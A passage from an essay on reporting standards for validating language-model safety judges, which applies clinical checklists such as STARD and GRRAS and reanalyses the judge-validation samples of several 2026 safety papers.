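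Reporting improved only a little after the first version of STARD. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations that found a mean gain of 1.4 items (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* checked 74 studies of bedside ultrasound against the 2015 list. The studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items, and only five included a statement that they had followed STARD. The raters' agreement on whether a study had reported an item had a kappa of only 0.54, so some of the standard's items are open to interpretation.

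Requiring authors to use the list may work better. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares articles that the journal *Radiology* published in 2015 and in 2019, when STARD was compulsory.

| Item | 2015 (39 articles) | 2019 (27 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Study objectives and hypotheses | 31% | 59% |
| Eligibility criteria | 82% | 85% |
| Where and when researchers found participants | 56% | 63% |
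| Consecutive, random or convenience series | 56% | 93% |

The improvement in reporting the type of sample is too large to be due to chance. The requirement may not have caused all of it, since the articles come from one journal and other things could have changed over four years.

One objection to these standards is that they improve how studies are described but not the studies themselves. An article that reports using a convenience sample satisfies the sampling item as well as one that reports using a random sample, so the rise from 56% to 93% could have happened without any change in how researchers recruited patients. *Smartphone-Based 3D Surface Imaging for Breast Anthropometry, Symmetry Assessment, and Volumetry*, a 2026 review that scored papers against GRRAS, states that its scores measure completeness of reporting and are not a formal assessment of bias. Bossuyt and colleagues concede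 that a list alone will not substantially improve even the reporting.

A checklist can still influence a study's design if researchers read it early enough. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* describes a statistical consultation on a difficult agreement study and argues that researchers must settle basic questions before they start. *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment*, a 2026 protocol, adapts the GRRAS reporting items into quality criteria that cover how studies selected their participants, whether the ratings were independent and how the researchers handled indeterminate data.

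The objection is also weaker for graders than for medical tests. A medical researcher who learns that a study recruited whichever patients were convenient usually cannot correct the result. In a safety evaluation, the grader has already given a verdict on every response, so a reader who knows how many responses the researchers sampled with each verdict can reweight the results in a few minutes. This works only if the researchers sampled at random and included some responses with each verdict.

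### Guidance for AI evaluation

Official guidance has concentrated on statistical uncertainty. According to Arawjo, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST have proposed guidelines under which evaluators would report confidence intervals and carry out "error mitigation" for language-model judges. Neither recommendation concerns how researchers choose the responses that people label. Arawjo complains that those who call for better statistics often don't recommend methods.

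Arawjo's own guidance, which accompanies the evalstats software, is more specific. By one rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The invented grader, at 0.42, only just qualifies. The software's corrections depend on the labelled rows being chosen at random, which evalstats cannot check because it works from a spreadsheet of scores.

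*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used language models as judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 had a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 tested the judge for any kind of bias. The review measures the rigour of validation by the number of experts and the testing for bias, neither of which shows whether the experts saw a representative set of outputs.

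The review proposes a framework, MedJUDGE, that covers validity, safety and accountability at three levels of clinical risk. The review also notes that agreement cannot distinguish an accurate judge from one that shares the evaluated model's gaps in knowledge. Expert labels can expose those gaps only if the labelled set includes outputs where the gaps matter.

In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) write that an evaluation should represent the real spectrum of disease, including unclear presentations, and that taking consecutive cases can help. For a safety grader, drawing validation items at random from the evaluation serves the same purpose. They also recommend using reporting checklists to help design evaluations, and mention TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical studies of language models.

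AI developers could include the flow table and the two-by-two table in the system cards they publish with new models. The tables would be especially useful when a developer changes its graders, as OpenAI did before its GPT-6 Astra card. If the card gave error counts for both the old and the new grader on the same random sample of human-labelled responses, readers could see how much of a change in the harm rate came from the grader.

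### A clinical study that followed STARD-AI

In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) applies the clinical standards to a language-model judge. The study tested whether a prompt could stop four models from giving overconfident medical answers when important information was missing. No reporting guideline covers this kind of benchmark, so Afrasyab followed the applicable principles of STARD-AI and related standards and completed an item-by-item checklist.

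The prompt cut unsafe answers from 49.3% to 24.7% when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge, but the reduction was only about half as large with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5. Three doctors then reviewed responses without knowing which model or prompt had produced them or how either judge had graded them. Afrasyab drew three sets for them and explained the purpose of each.

| Set | Responses | How Afrasyab chose them | Purpose |
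|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 120 | Balanced across models and prompts | Check the judge against doctors |
| Adjudication | 90 | Extra responses that GPT-5.4-nano called unsafe and Claude called safe | See which judge the doctors sided with |
| Enriched | 72 | By type of prompt and missing information, ignoring both judges' verdicts | Estimate sensitivity |

The paper reports what happened to responses that doctors marked "cannot judge". In the enriched set, 66 of the 72 responses were usable. A majority of doctors called six of these unsafe, and GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six. The published specificity of 0.55 implies that it also flagged 27 of the 60 safe responses, so a reader can reconstruct the two-by-two table. With only six unsafe responses, the confidence interval for the 100% sensitivity runs from 61% to 100%.

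In the adjudication set, 21 of the 90 responses were excluded because they were cut off or otherwise impossible to judge, and a disproportionate number of these had been called unsafe by both judges. Afrasyab also excluded one doctor's labels for this set, but took care to report them. That doctor had called 87.8% of the responses unsafe, compared with 5.8% in the validation set, and had given near-identical reasons for 79 of the 90.

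The detail is enough to show a weakness in the sensitivity estimate. Afrasyab correctly calls the estimate unbiased by the judge, since the judges' verdicts played no part in choosing the responses. But the enriched set included responses to a prompt that ordered models to commit to a definite answer, and the main comparison did not use that prompt. Of the eight responses in the set that at least one doctor called unsafe, seven came from that prompt. If forced answers are more blatantly overconfident than ordinary ones, the judge's sensitivity in the main comparison could be lower than estimated, and a bigger sample of the same kind would not resolve this.

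### A safety paper with 152 labelled responses

Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) report enough in *Dialectics of Alignment* for a reader to correct some of their results. They trained models to answer harmful requests safely and informatively, and used GPT-4o to classify the responses as safe or unsafe. To check these classifications, three of the authors each labelled 152 responses, 76 that GPT-4o had classified as unsafe and 76 as safe. The paper describes the sampling as uniform, which presumably means random within each class.

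The paper reports each labeller's disagreements as counts. The last column below applies these counts to SafeMoE-XL, the paper's best-performing model. GPT-4o flagged 9.2% of that model's responses in the main test.

| Labeller | Flagged but judged safe | Unflagged but judged unsafe | Sensitivity in the 152 | Sensitivity if 9.2% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 76 | 1 of 76 | 99% | 87% |
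| 2 | 5 of 76 | 0 of 76 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 15 of 76 | 3 of 76 | 95% | 67% |

Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a "strictly conservative proxy" for people because it made more false alarms than misses in their sample. But half of the responses in that sample were flagged, compared with about 9% of SafeMoE-XL's responses. At the error rates averaged across labellers, misses would outnumber false alarms for any model with fewer than about 13% of its responses flagged. Correcting for these errors would raise SafeMoE-XL's harm rate slightly, from 9.2% to 9.7%.

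For Mistral-7B, the starting model, the same correction lowers the harm rate from 82.6% to about 73%. The improvement is still very large, so the paper's main result does not depend on GPT-4o being conservative. This assumes that GPT-4o makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models. Readers cannot test that assumption because the description of the human check omits which models wrote the 152 responses.

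Readers also cannot work out the majority label for each response, because the counts do not show which responses each labeller disputed. The majority could have rejected between 0 and 12 of GPT-4o's 76 flags, so GPT-4o's precision against the majority label could be anywhere from 84% to 100%. The paper does not report whether the labellers could see GPT-4o's verdicts. Publishing one row per response, with the verdict and the three labels, would have let readers work out the majority labels and how often the labellers agreed with each other.

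A reader can catch a small mistake from even these basic counts. The paper reports an average disagreement of 11.33% on flagged responses, but 27 disagreements in 228 labels is 11.8%.

Hashemzadeh and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with other automated graders on 500 responses from five models. On SafeMoE-XL's responses, GPT-5 agreed with GPT-4o 91.1% of the time and Claude Opus 90.5%. But GPT-4o had called 90.8% of that model's responses safe in the main test, so if the 500 responses had a similar mix, a grader that called everything safe would have agreed with GPT-4o about as often. The comparison is much more informative for SafeMoE-Qwen, a smaller model whose responses GPT-4o called safe 62.4% of the time. There, GPT-5 and Claude Opus agreed with GPT-4o on 91.8% and 93.7% of responses, far more than a grader that called everything safe would have.

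### A safety paper with 80 balanced samples

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports less about its validation, and a reader can recover much less from it. The study tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. Two language-model judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored the reasoning and the answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 (safe) to 5 (severe). A score of 4 or more on any principle counted as unsafe. Unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer was a "leak", and safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer was an "escape".

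Three people scored 80 samples, each either the reasoning or the answer from one model. The paper describes the sample as balanced and covering the different types of failure. Agreement between the judges and people on whether a score was 4 or more had an average kappa of 0.71 for reasoning and 0.74 for answers. Agreement among the people was lower, at 0.62 and 0.68, which is good evidence that the judges apply the scale about as consistently as people do on these samples.

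The paper does not include a two-by-two table or report how many samples of each type there were, how the researchers picked them within a type, which of the 15 models produced them, or whether the labellers could see the judges' scores. It describes the validation as 1,600 scored samples, but there were only 80 samples, each scored 20 times. Scores for the same text are related, so they contain less information than scores for 1,600 separate responses would.

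Without those facts, a reader cannot tell how accurate the judges were in the main evaluation, where failures were much rarer. The 15 models leaked on between 0.02% and 3.05% of about 41,000 prompts. Kappa can fall steeply when a class becomes rare, as it does for the invented grader.

GPT-OSS-20B had the fewest reported leaks, at 0.02%, or about eight prompts. The judges therefore rarely raised a false alarm of this kind for that model, at most about eight times, but a reader cannot tell how many of those leaks were real.

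A case counts as a leak when the judges rate the reasoning unsafe and the answer safe, so missing an unsafe answer can increase the number of leaks. Leaks are the main evidence for the paper's claim that checking only final answers overlooks unsafe reasoning. Agreement on separate pieces of reasoning and separate answers does not show how often the judges get both verdicts right on the same case.

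The validation also tested something slightly different from the grader used in the main evaluation. *Chain of Risk* reports the average agreement between each judge and each person, but its harm rates come from the mean of the two judges' scores. If one judge gives a 5 and the other a 2, the mean is 3.5 and the response passes on that principle, although one judge scored it as a severe violation. The combined grader could be better or worse than either judge alone.

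The validation would have been far more useful if people had also labelled two small random samples. If they had labelled both the reasoning and the answer for 50 leaks, the share they confirmed would have estimated the precision of the paper's most important category. Labelling a sample of cases that the judges called safe at both stages would have given an estimate of how many failures the judges missed.
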